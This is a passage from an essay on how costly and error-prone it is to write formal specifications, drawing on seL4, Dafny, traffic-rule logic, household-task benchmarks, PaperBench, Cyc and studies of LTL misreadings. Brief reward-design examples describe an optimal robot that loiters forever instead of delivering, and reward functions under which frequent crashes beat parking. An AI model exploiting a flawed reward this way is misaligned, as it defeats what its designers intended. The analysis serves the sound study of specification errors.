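A team can save most of this labour by specifying the design without proving that the code follows it. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have done this since 2011 with TLA+, a specification language by Leslie Lamport. They describe how the parts of a distributed system should cooperate, and software searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a requirement, such as never losing data. This can reveal a faulty design before anyone builds it, but it does not show that the finished program follows the design.

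Older kernel projects give an idea of how labour divides between specification and proof. In the late 1970s, the team behind UCLA Secure Unix finished 90 per cent of its specification and 20 per cent of its proofs about the code in five person-years. Another project of the time, the Provably Secure Operating System, concentrated on the design and never completed a substantial proof about the code.

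Klein and colleagues discuss INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial kernel whose proof of isolation applies to a detailed model written by hand. Only a careful informal argument links the model to the code, so the code may contain errors that the model lacks. The model can also become less accurate over time, because nothing forces anyone to update it when a programmer changes the code.

### Specifying a system that already exists

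The specification for a system that is already running has to match behaviour that nobody fully wrote down. In *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who had worked on substantial projects in Dafny, a programming language. Some of these projects replaced or modelled existing software. In Dafny, the programmer gives each piece of code a contract that states what must be true before the code runs and what the code guarantees afterwards. An automatic prover then tries to show that the code meets the contract.

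The interviewees pieced their specifications together from documentation, tests and code. Documentation was often vague or incomplete. Tests showed correct behaviour only for particular inputs, so the interviewees had to generalise from them. The code contained every detail, including many that did not matter. One interviewee called it "extremely time-consuming" to work out the abstract properties from Java code.

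Two interviewees avoided guessing by first writing each requirement in ordinary language, with fixed meanings for words such as "must" and "may". Amazon's tool Duvet then copied the requirements into the relevant places in the code, where a programmer translated them into contracts. One of the two described the process as highly effective, but it also meant writing more text and keeping it current.

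The best check on a specification was to run the verified program alongside the old one and compare their outputs. One team had already tested its program on many generated inputs, but months of real traffic still revealed seven or eight differences. In each case, the verified code satisfied its specification but behaved differently from the system that customers relied on.

### Writing contracts in practice

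One interviewee's example shows how easily a contract can be too weak. The method *applyDiscount* takes an amount and a percentage between 0 and 100, and its contract guarantees only that the result is not negative. The interviewee noticed that this guarantee would hold even for percentages above 100, so the upper limit was unnecessary for the proof. This suggests that whoever wrote the contract had a stronger guarantee in mind. The proposed addition is roughly that the result must not exceed the original amount.

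Even the stronger contract doesn't specify whether the method should return the discount or the price after the discount. For a 10 per cent discount on 100 euros, the code returns 10, but the method's name could just as well mean that it should return 90. Both contracts accept either answer, and they also accept a method that always returns zero.

The prover cannot detect a weak contract, so reviewers have to find it. Some interviewees found these reviews unusually large because one change could affect the specification, the code with its proof, and the program that Dafny generates in another language. Reviewers generally skipped the proofs, which the software had checked, and concentrated on the specifications. Contracts for outside libraries needed special care because the prover assumes they are correct without checking them. In one case, somebody changed a library without updating its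 contract, so the proofs relied on a description that was no longer true.

Proving also takes labour, even with an automatic prover. Several interviewees had seen proofs fail after trivial changes, such as adding an element to the program's state or updating the prover. One team spent a month restructuring its code to make the proofs stable. As projects grew, proofs about the higher levels of a program involved more and more definitions, even though Dafny checks each method separately, which should keep the effort per method roughly constant. One interviewee was "not confident that things would work" if the project were twice as big.

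Once a specification existed, it also saved work. Programmers could see from a failed proof what a change had affected, and several felt able to make optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky. But two interviewees wrote no contracts for simple functions they had already tested well, because they expected a proof to add nothing.

Mugnier and colleagues found their interviewees through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and recommendations. All of them had built a project of more than 500 lines, and most had at least four years' experience. People who tried Dafny and gave up would probably report that it took more labour.

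### Which systems get specified

The same bias affects the whole record, because teams choose systems they expect to be able to specify, and mostly publish the effort for those they finish. The Verisoft-XT project set out to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one machine, but abandoned the proof and demonstrated its techniques on a small, idealised system instead, so no table of proof sizes includes Hyper-V.

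The people writing the seL4 proofs could ask the kernel's designers to rearrange the code, which they could not have done with an arbitrary kernel. Klein and colleagues consider this essential to finishing in the time available. The team also limited the scope of the proof. In 2014, it assumed that the start-up code, hand-written assembly code and cache management were correct, and its proof did not cover the Intel version.

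The scope of the specification matters even more. The kernel provides mechanisms, such as separating two programs or letting them exchange messages. Whoever builds a system on seL4 decides which programs to separate and what messages they should exchange, decisions that Klein and colleagues call policy. The kernel can serve an open-ended range of uses with a closed specification because the specification does not cover the purpose of any of those uses.

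Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter, flew with the seL4 kernel on its mission computer. Some of its software ran on Linux, which is far too large to verify, so the engineers used seL4 to confine Linux to a compartment and limit what it could reach. They didn't have to specify what Linux was supposed to do. A team of professional attackers received full control of Linux and failed to break out or disrupt the rest of the system.

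## What happens to the cost when a task has no clear boundary?

Unlike the seL4 team, anyone who specifies "keep the flat tidy" has to describe the purpose itself and every situation that affects it.

### Three rates of growth

Suppose the author of the tidy-flat specification has identified *m* conditions that matter, such as crumbs on the floor, a sleeping baby or a half-finished jigsaw. The number of clauses depends on how these conditions affect one another:

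- If each condition calls for the same response whatever else is true, *m* clauses are enough.
- If any two conditions can conflict, the author may need a clause for every pair. There are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten conditions and 4,950 for a hundred.
- If the right response depends on the whole combination, there are 2^*m* cases, which is 1,024 for ten conditions and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

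Which of these applies depends on the particular flat and the people who live in it. Most tasks probably fall somewhere in between. If only 30 of the 4,950 pairs conflict, the specification needs about 130 clauses, but the author still has to find those 30. Checking every pair at one minute each takes more than 80 hours. Checking time can therefore grow with the number of pairs even when the text grows much more slowly.

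The author can also slow the growth by organising the specification differently. A default such as "put away whatever is lying about" covers most objects with one clause and leaves only the exceptions to write. Ranking the hundred conditions by importance settles all 4,950 possible conflicts, and a sorting program can produce the ranking with at most 573 questions of the form "which of these two matters more?" Dividing the conditions into ten groups of ten leaves 450 pairs of conditions within groups and 45 pairs of groups to consider.

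These methods work only if the task has the right structure. A ranking requires the order to be the same in every situation, but the jigsaw matters more than a clear table unless guests are coming to dinner. Grouping by room requires that the rooms don't affect one another, but a baby sleeping in one room limits noise in all of them.

### Why the list of conditions stays incomplete

So far, we have assumed that the author knows all *m* conditions. In the late 1970s, the AI pioneer John McCarthy described a reason such lists stay incomplete, which he called the qualification problem. In a classic puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat. A full statement of when the boat can cross would have to mention that it has oars, that it doesn't leak, and so on, and somebody can always think of another obstacle. Likewise, a robot can vacuum the hall only if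 its battery is charged, its bag has room, no shoelace is in the way and the floor isn't freshly varnished, among other conditions.

McCarthy's remedy was to let the computer assume that nothing is abnormal unless it has information to the contrary. The person specifying the task writes that if the robot vacuums a room and nothing is abnormal, the room becomes clean. Each exception then takes one more sentence, such as "wet varnish is abnormal", and the original rule doesn't change.

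Defaults make exceptions easy to add, but they weaken what a proof can establish. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never invalidates a conclusion, but with defaults it can. A proof that the hall will be clean therefore holds only if no unlisted abnormality occurs. Defaults can also conflict. If the robot should clear tables by default and leave unfinished games alone by default, a jigsaw on the table triggers both, and the author has to decide which takes precedence. Finding such conflicts again means comparing pairs of defaults.

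### When it is rational to leave gaps

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) models how the cost of describing the world and the parties' behaviour can make contracts incomplete in two ways. A *rigid* contract doesn't adapt the parties' obligations enough to circumstances, like an instruction to vacuum at ten every morning whether or not the baby is asleep. A contract that leaves *discretion* doesn't describe the required behaviour in enough detail, like an instruction to "do something about the kitchen".

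In a later model, from *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (2008), Battigalli and Maggi make the cost of writing proportional to the amount of detail. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each clause costs €20 to write and check. Leaving out the most important exception would cost the household €1,000 in expected damage, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on. The seventh clause saves €20.41 and is just worth writing, but the eighth saves only €15.63. Stopping after seven clauses leaves about €133 in expected damage from all the remaining exceptions.

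If the price of a clause falls to €5, it pays to write 14 clauses, and the remaining loss falls to about €69. Cutting the price by three quarters doubles the length of the specification and halves the remaining loss, but the specification is still incomplete. If the author also has to check each new clause against every earlier one, at €1 per pair, it pays to stop after eight clauses, and the cost of checking cancels most of the benefit of cheaper writing.

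The parties in the 2008 model deal with each other repeatedly, so they can also settle matters as they arise, or start with a fixed default contract and amend it when exceptions come up. A household robot could do the same by asking what to do with an unfamiliar object, but a car travelling at 120 km/h usually can't wait for an answer.

Some gaps in a specification do no harm. The blog post *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* describes a request for a unit converter in "a textbox on a website". The request leaves open whether the program should multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, but it is sufficient if the requester is happy with any of them. The parties in the contract model know which exceptions they are leaving out and roughly what each would cost, but the author of an open-ended specification often doesn't, so the gaps may do much more damage than the author expects.

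### Traffic rules

Even traffic rules, which legislators have written down and courts have interpreted for decades, rarely contain the detail an engineer would expect, as Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues observe in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) likewise describe the rules as fuzzy in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They found no earlier work that offered a consistent set of machine-readable rules for even one driving domain, and wrote one for dual carriageways in LTL.

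Also in 2020, *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, covered nine rules for German motorways. They drew on the German road traffic regulations, an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, then translated it into metric temporal logic, a version of LTL with explicit time limits.

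One of the rules forbids driving faster than the traffic in a lane to the left, with three exceptions. A car may drive slightly faster if the traffic on the left is queued, slow or congested. It may also drive faster if a broad line separates it from the traffic on the left, or if it is on an access ramp and the traffic on the main carriageway is flowing freely.

The formula needs a number for each vague term. In the published version, traffic is congested if at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane are driving at 10 km/h or less. The limit is 30 km/h for slow-moving traffic and 60 km/h for a queue, and "slightly faster" means less than 20 km/h faster. With these values, all congested or slow-moving traffic also counts as a queue, so the formula would mean the same if it mentioned only queues.

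The table of parameters for the nine rules has 24 entries. Some describe vehicles or sensors, but others settle questions that the law leaves open, and those choices can matter a great deal. The formula for a safe distance uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and assumes very hard braking. For two cars driving at 120 km/h, it requires a gap of about 13 metres. German drivers learn to leave half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 60 metres at that speed.

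Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested, mainly because 37 per cent failed to keep a safe distance and 22 per cent broke a speed limit. The recordings can't show whether a court would agree with these verdicts. Three other rules, including the duty to form an emergency lane in congestion, had perfect scores because the relevant situations never occurred. Such a result, called a vacuous pass, provides almost no evidence that a formula is right.

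### From the motorway to the junction

Two years later, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended this work to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They formalised five rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. They left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams, police officers' signals, congestion and obstructed views.

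A junction involves many more conditions than a motorway, and the formalisation avoids having to handle some of their combinations separately. It ranks priority signs by giving each of the sixteen signs a value from 0 to 5 for each direction a vehicle may take, 40 values in all. Software compares two values to decide who goes first. Without the ranking, up to 780 pairs would have had to be considered.

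Turning directions have no such ranking. Each of two vehicles can turn left, turn right or go straight, which gives nine combinations. The formulas for two of the rules list each relevant combination separately, and Maierhofer and colleagues had to shorten both lists to fit them into the paper. A third vehicle would make 27 combinations, but the rules compare the car with one other vehicle at a time, so the formulas don't get longer.

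This assumes that traffic at a junction consists of independent pairs, which is not always true. If four cars reach a junction without signs at the same moment, each has another on its right. All four can obey the rule by waiting, but then nobody moves. Maierhofer and colleagues mention that in some countries the right of way can't be determined in this situation.

Ordinary driving can depart far from a formal definition, as it does with stop signs. The regulations require drivers to stop at the sign, and the formula defines this as standing still for three seconds within a metre of the line. In recordings from two junctions, about 90 per cent of vehicles satisfied the formula, but most of these never had to stop at the sign. Many drivers who did have to stop rolled slowly over the line or stopped just beyond it.

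The formalisation therefore covers the harder parts of the task less fully. In Germany in 2019, the two categories of error that occur mainly at junctions caused 36.5 per cent of car accidents, compared with 26.9 per cent for insufficient distance and inappropriate speed. Neither paper reports how many hours the work took. *TR2MTL* (2024), a paper on translating traffic rules automatically, still described the earlier manual work as covering selected rules for particular situations, such as overtaking or keeping a safe distance.

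### A thousand household activities

Households mostly follow habits rather than official rules like those for traffic. To find out which objects matter for the 1,000 crowdsourced definitions in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, workers collected five instruction articles per activity and software extracted the nouns. The final vocabulary has 2,964 types of object. The project had to add nearly half of them because a standard dictionary database lacked a suitable entry.

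This kind of vocabulary needs a lot of supporting knowledge. Workers and a language model recorded which objects can be cooked, sliced, folded or filled. Others set the temperature at which each food counts as cooked, which is 74 °C for a chicken leg and 58 °C for squash. Further rules require an abrasive such as emery paper for removing rust, and specify that strawberries, ice, lemon juice and agave syrup become a smoothie in a blender. The formal definition of an activity is short partly because this information is stored elsewhere.

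The project also uses defaults to settle unclear cases. In the earlier collection of 100 chores by Srivastava and colleagues, a window counted as open even if it was only slightly open. In the larger collection, the software replaces "not open" with "closed", on the assumption that this is what the writer meant. It handles "not filled" and "not folded" the same way. The authors call this assumption strong but generally safe.

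The two collections are rare evidence of how a vocabulary grows. The simulator for the 100 chores had 391 categories of object, and the one for the 1,000 activities has 1,949. Ten times as many activities needed about five times as many categories. Most objects appear in only a few activities, so new activities keep requiring new categories, although fewer each time. The comparison is rough because the larger collection also added offices, shops and restaurants. It also counts only categories, so it doesn't measure how the exceptions grow.

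Many exceptions never arose because the project had already excluded activities that take more than a day, depend on taste or smell, need very precise arrangement, or involve other people or live animals. Its definitions therefore can't cover a baby asleep next door, guests on their way to dinner or a cat on the clean laundry, which are the conditions that make it hard to specify how to keep a flat tidy.

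Reviewers gave the finished definitions an average of 4.975 out of 5 for being reasonable. They judged whether the listed objects and goals were relevant, but not whether the list was complete. As with the traffic rules, there is no figure for the total labour.

### Grading the replication of research

For tasks that are harder to put into logic, a detailed marking scheme, or rubric, can replace a formal specification. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to assess whether an AI system has replicated a machine-learning paper from scratch. Each rubric is a tree that starts with the requirement that the system has reproduced the paper and divides it into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. Each of these smallest requirements gets a pass or a fail, and the overall score is a weighted average.

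The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements. The shortest rubric has 69 and the longest has 1,963, and the five longest contain 65 per cent of them. In the longest, 1,815 requirements concern whether particular experiments ran, probably because the paper tests many combinations of settings and the rubric lists each one. Papers of similar length can therefore need rubrics of very different sizes.

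*PaperBench* is also the only one of these projects to report labour per specification. Each rubric took "many tens of hours", spread over several weeks. Two research engineers wrote a draft, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the original paper's authors corrected it. If "many tens" means 50 to 90 hours, each of the smallest requirements took 7 to 13 minutes on average. At 90 hours each, all 20 rubrics would have taken one person about a working year. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted.

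This was the cost of specifying work that somebody had already finished and written up. Even so, the papers left out so much that every rubric needed an addendum with the original author's clarifications and a statement of which parts of the paper are out of scope. Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid.

The rubrics take less work to write than a formal specification would because they leave interpretation to a judge. For example, one requirement is that a program divides a reward into 32 bins in a particular way, and somebody has to read the code to decide whether it does. People needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the project used a language model, which scored 0.83 on a measure of agreement with human experts where 1 is perfect. According to Starace and colleagues, a more reliable judge would allow a less detailed rubric.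 The author of a rubric can thus write less by accepting a risk of wrong judgments, much as the parties to a contract can leave a question to a court.

### Writing down common sense

The largest attempt to formalise an unbounded subject began in 1984, when Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in Austin, Texas. Its aim was to write down, in a language a computer could reason with, the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as that water flows downhill and that dead people stay dead. A robot that has to interpret "keep the flat tidy" needs knowledge of this kind, so Cyc, though not a task specification itself, gives some idea of how much work it would take to formalise what the instruction leaves out.

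In 1986, Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. The project continued for decades, used well over a thousand person-years and accumulated tens of millions of statements. The two sizes are not strictly comparable, because the later totals include simple facts as well as rules. But the labour exceeded the estimate several times over, and the collection was still not complete.

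The Cyc project relied on both methods that slow the growth of a specification. Most statements in Cyc hold by default and allow exceptions. The designers also divided the knowledge into contexts called microtheories, which have to be consistent internally but not with one another. For example, Dracula can be a vampire in the context of fiction while vampires don't exist in the context of everyday life. Dividing the knowledge this way greatly reduces the number of statements that somebody has to compare, but someone then has to determine which context applies to a given question.

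Most AI researchers turned instead to systems that learn from data. Language models now pick up much everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing it down as rules. This avoids Cyc's labour costs but leaves no explicit list of statements that software could check a robot's behaviour against.

### Is there a specification to find?

So far, the difficulty has been that a full specification would be too long or too expensive. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a US company that applies formal methods for clients, argues that for most systems, no precise and coherent specification can be written at all with present methods.

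The article distinguishes between what is expensive and what is difficult. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be absurdly expensive, but specialists know how to do it because they have verified a compiler before. Nobody knows how to verify a web browser, because nobody can state exactly what a browser should do. According to Galois, the systems that suit formal specification have five properties:

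- Fairly simple mathematics can describe them.
- The description helps people or software to reason about the system.
- There is a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings.
- Designers and users agree on the description.
- The description changes little when the system does.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels have these properties, and they are the best-known successes of formal verification. Most other systems have too many partial specifications that contradict one another. Clients have given Galois anything from two slides to a 7,000-page requirements document. When Galois staff found a difference between a document and the system, the client often said it didn't matter or that the company had changed that part six months earlier. When staff asked whether the system should allow some unusual behaviour, the client often hadn't thought about it.

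The article's main evidence comes from PDF, the document format. PDF has an official standard, a huge number of example files and many programs that read it. But users blame the program when a file won't open, so every program tries to repair faulty files, and each does so differently. The company Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection as good or bad. After working for several years with the organisation that maintains the standard, it had a formal specification that matched neither what real programs do nor what they should do.

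The other cases support part of this argument. Traffic law doesn't define "slightly faster" as 20 km/h, but Maierhofer and colleagues chose that number, and the resulting rule is precise enough for a computer to check. People made similar choices when they wrote the definitions of household activities and the grading rubrics. In each case, they created a new specification for a limited part of the task rather than finding an existing one.

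The new specification is then useful only if the people affected accept it. A research paper's author can decide what counts as replicating it, and a family can decide what counts as tidy in its own flat. No one has that authority over all PDF readers, and a research group can't decide for the courts how close together cars may drive. The claim that specifications "don't exist" is therefore too strong for tasks where one person or institution can decide. It is more convincing where many people already rely on different versions.

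*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, gives a more optimistic estimate, though it calls specification the Achilles' heel of formal verification. It proposes a shared set of eight to ten large specifications for basic software and estimates that they would take 10 to 15 person-years each, or 100 to 120 in total. They would cover subjects such as processor instruction sets, cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels, databases and compilers. Most of these are on Galois' list of suitable systems or resemble systems on it, so the two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. The estimate can't be extended to browsers or household robots.

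### Why these cases do not form one curve

We can't arrange these projects by open-endedness to see how the cost rises, because their specifications come in different units. A traffic rule is a formula with several temporal and logical operators, a requirement in a rubric is a sentence for a judge to interpret, and a statement in Cyc may be a single fact. Even within one project, the size of a specification depends on how much of the work is moved into a vocabulary, a table of parameters or a judge. Only *PaperBench* reports labour for each specification. For seL4, by contrast, researchers could compare specification and code within one system, and found that their lengths grew together almost linearly.

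Coverage is harder still to compare. To know what fraction of motorway driving nine rules cover, somebody would have to count all the rules and exceptions a driver needs, which by definition nobody can do for an open-ended task. A project can seem cheap simply because it leaves more out. The five rules for junctions would probably have cost much more if they had included cyclists and pedestrians, but no one has published that cost.

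Most failed attempts at specification go unreported, as in industrial verification. *PaperBench* considered only papers with enough detail to replicate, and approached the writers of 42 papers to find 20 who would help. Galois' account of PDF is unusual because it describes years of competent work that did not produce an accepted specification.

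## How often do people write or read specifications wrongly?

Motorway driving and PDF were hard to specify because nobody had listed all the requirements or settled the disagreements about them. People also make mistakes when the requirement is a single clear sentence, and several research groups have measured how often.

### Translating between English and logic

At Brown University, Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate sentences into LTL and formulas into English. They began in 2020 with 90 students, who answered questions and wrote new ones for their classmates. The researchers then used the questions that revealed the most misunderstandings in three later surveys. In one question, participants have to write a formula that means a red light never stays on for three steps in a row.

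In the first of these surveys, 57 students took part after four lectures, a lab session and two assignments. The second went to 29 researchers who already knew LTL, most of them in formal methods. In the third, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud. When writing formulas, both groups of students were wrong 47 per cent of the time and the researchers 28 per cent. All three groups made fewer mistakes translating formulas into English, with the students wrong 23 and 24 per cent of the time and the researchers 15 per cent.

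The researchers each wrote only two formulas, so 28 per cent is about 16 wrong answers out of 58. If the answers were independent, any true rate between about 18 and 40 per cent would fit this result.

### A missing "always"

The commonest mistake was to leave out the operator G, which happened in 64 of the 398 formulas that people wrote in the three surveys. The parcel robot's ban on entering the laboratory while the warning light is on shows what this does. The correct formula is:

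G((*w* ∧ ¬*l*) → X ¬*l*)

Without the G, it becomes:

(*w* ∧ ¬*l*) → X ¬*l*

The second version applies only to the first step, because it has no G or F in front. It looks plausible because the English sentence "if the light is on and the robot is outside, it stays outside" doesn't contain the word "always" either. Take the trace {}, {*w*}, {*l*, *w*}, {*d*}, {*d*}, and so on. The light is off at the first step, so the "if" part is false and the trace satisfies the formula, even though the robot walks into the laboratory at the third step with the light on. The trace violates the version with G because of what happens between the second step and the third.

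Several of the researchers also made another mistake. Suppose a care robot must give a patient a tablet exactly once, and *t* means that it is giving one. Many people would write F(*t* ∧ X G ¬*t*), which means that at some step the robot gives a tablet and never does so again. A robot that gives five tablets and then stops satisfies this formula, because it gives none after the fifth. The correct formula, ¬*t* U (*t* ∧ X G ¬*t*), also rules out earlier tablets.

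Both mistakes make the specification weaker than its author intended, so a faulty system can pass. Misreading can have a similar effect. Nine of the 11 students who thought aloud believed at some point that *x* U *y* can be true even if *y* never happens. Someone who believes this may read "keep charging until the battery is full" without noticing that the formula also requires the battery to become full.

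Greenman and colleagues, who study these errors, mistakenly write that nothing can satisfy (G *r*) U ¬*r*. Any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because an "until" formula is true immediately if its right-hand side is.

### Finite traces and training

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also covered the variant of LTL in which every trace ends. This difference can drastically change what a formula means. On an infinite trace, G(*r* → X(¬*r* ∧ X *r*)) means that whenever the red light is on, it goes off at the next step and comes on again at the one after. On a finite trace, the same formula is true only if the red light is never on, because each red step requires another one two steps later and the trace eventually runs out. Seven answers missed this, including one with the explanation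 that the trace must have at least three steps.

| Participants | Formulas written wrongly | Formulas read wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 22 students in Britain, 2023 | 21% | 16% |
| 18 students in Britain, 2024 | 25% | 16% |
| 24 participants from a research symposium on finite traces | 34% | 20% |
| 31 students in the US, after reading a textbook | 66% | 48% |
| 24 students from the same US course, after a lecture | 63% | 39% |

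The table shows that experts still make these errors, even on questions about a panel with three lights. It does not show that British students understand the logic better than the researchers who study it, because the groups answered different sets of questions, and the symposium participants had 15 minutes and no introduction to the notation.

In the two US rows, a lecture barely changed the error rate for writing formulas, although the second set of questions was harder. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that generates multiple-choice questions for people who need more practice. Each wrong option contains a known mistake, such as a missing G ("always"), and the site asks more questions about the mistakes that a user tends to make. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and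 got 23 per cent wrong. A missing G was again the most frequent cause.

This percentage can't show whether users learned anything, because the site deliberately asks them about their weak points. In the talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) analysed whether users' answers improve as they answer more questions, allowing for differences between students and formulas. Such an analysis can detect improvement with practice, but a comparison group is needed to tell whether the tutor works better than an ordinary set of exercises.

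### Would this specification keep the agent safe?

To approve a specification, a reader has to read it correctly and then decide whether everything it permits is acceptable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well 62 people could make that judgment with signal temporal logic.

Each participant judged 30 games of capture the flag on a grid. The blue side had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. For each game, participants saw a map and a specification for blue's movements, and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it and still loses.

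On average, 45 per cent of the answers were right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would give 33 per cent, but half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so a participant who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50 per cent.

The participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan, when they should have looked for a losing one. They also reanalysed the answers from Brown about whether a trace satisfies a formula, and found signs of the same tendency.

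People who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants most familiar with the subject were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so a project manager couldn't use their confidence to judge their answers. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree did not measurably help, although participants preferred the English. Longer specifications were not significantly harder, but the longest had only 49 symbols.

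Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve on this with 55 people and a simpler game. The agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without moving next to a red player, and participants only had to say whether the specification guaranteed that it would. Some gave only their judgment. Others had to draw three winning routes before approving a specification, or one losing route before rejecting it. For some of these people, the software also checked that each route met the specification.

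The average score was 65 per cent, and guessing would give 50. People scored 62 per cent on average without drawing, 66 with drawing and 67 with drawing and checking, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The scores exclude eight people who gave up. Drawing roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Where the software didn't check the routes, 34 per cent of them violated the specification.

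Drawing correct routes did not protect people from approving a bad specification. When a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it had drawn routes that met it more often than people who rejected it. Three winning routes are easy to find under such a specification, but other permitted routes may still lose. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for any permitted way for it to get caught. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between good and bad specifications, so the general bias towards approval did not recur.

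### Errors in working practice

In these experiments people worked alone on artificial puzzles. Records from real projects are less systematic, but they contain the same sort of mistake.

The earliest figure comes from IBM's research laboratory in Haifa. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997) reported that typically 20 per cent of the formulas for a new hardware design passed vacuously in the first verification runs, which means they passed for a trivial reason, like the emergency-lane rule in the traffic recordings. They said that every vacuous pass revealed a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its surroundings. The figure summarises the engineers' experience. It covers only this kind of fault, so the total share of faulty formulas was probably higher.

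Specification errors can also remain after a proof is finished. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three systems that other researchers had verified. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in unverified code that linked the verified part to the network and the operating system, two were in the verification tools and three were in the specifications. One faulty specification did not require the system to carry out each client's request exactly once. They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, but the specifications had no comparable protection.

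People make a different mistake when they write reward functions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards for a simple simulated task. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it seemed on its own, whereas a learning algorithm maximizes the total over time. Suppose a designer gives the parcel robot 10 points for a delivery, which ends the run, and 1 point for every step near room 4, because being close seems better than being far away. With the discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, waiting outside the door forever is worth 100 points, so the optimal robot never delivers the parcel.

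Published research contains such errors too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to reward functions from papers on self-driving cars and found flaws in almost all of them. One check calculates how often a car can crash before driving it scores lower than leaving it parked. Even under the most cautious function they examined, a car that crashed far more often than a drunk teenage driver would have scored higher than a parked one.

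Software tests can act as a specification when nobody has written a better one. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that became a standard measure of how well AI systems fix bugs. A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests that come with the task. In 2024, OpenAI had three professional developers screen each task and kept only those that seemed fair. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions.

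OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model often failed and found faulty tests or descriptions in 59 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Because OpenAI didn't pick these tasks at random, the 59 per cent can't be applied to the whole set of 500. But the roughly 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16 per cent of that set, even though three developers had reviewed each task.

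### How the errors add up

A specification is correct only if all its clauses are. If each clause is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* clauses are correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Errors per clause | Ten clauses all right | A hundred clauses all right |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 3.7% | practically 0% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

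At the researchers' error rate of 28 per cent, a specification of ten clauses would almost certainly contain a mistake. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting a hundred clauses all correct, the author could make only one error per thousand clauses. If a specification becomes ten times longer, its author's error rate has to fall to about a tenth of what it was to keep the same chance of getting it entirely right.

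These figures probably exaggerate the risk for an engineer writing simple clauses. Greenman and colleagues selected questions that had already misled people, and the participants could not test their formulas in a tool. Some of the students' formulas that were counted as wrong were right under a slightly different reading of the English.

Errors also tend to cluster, because a person with a misconception repeats it. In the study of finite traces, just 14 people wrote the 24 answers that contained the "exactly once" mistake. For the same average error rate, clustering makes a flawless specification more likely. Suppose half of all people never make a mistake and the other half get 56 per cent of their clauses wrong. The average error rate is still 28 per cent, but the chance of ten correct clauses is now 50 per cent.

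Review reduces errors further. If a reviewer missed 15 per cent of the mistakes, the rate at which the researchers misread formulas, only 4.2 per cent of clauses would remain wrong, and ten clauses would all be right 65 per cent of the time. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, but two people who both believe that F *t* refers to the first tablet will agree on the same wrong formula. A reviewer who tends to approve will also miss more than 15 per cent of mistakes.

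The risk is probably higher for an open-ended task than the table suggests. The survey questions concerned two or three lights, and participants received the requirement as a finished sentence. Somebody specifying how to keep a flat tidy has to work out the requirement first. The calculation also counts only mistakes within clauses, so it leaves out missing clauses and clauses that are individually correct but conflict with each other.

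Mistakes also aren't always serious, and many in the seL4 specification were only typing errors. The important figure is the number of mistakes that remain after people have used the available checks.

### What the checks catch and what they miss

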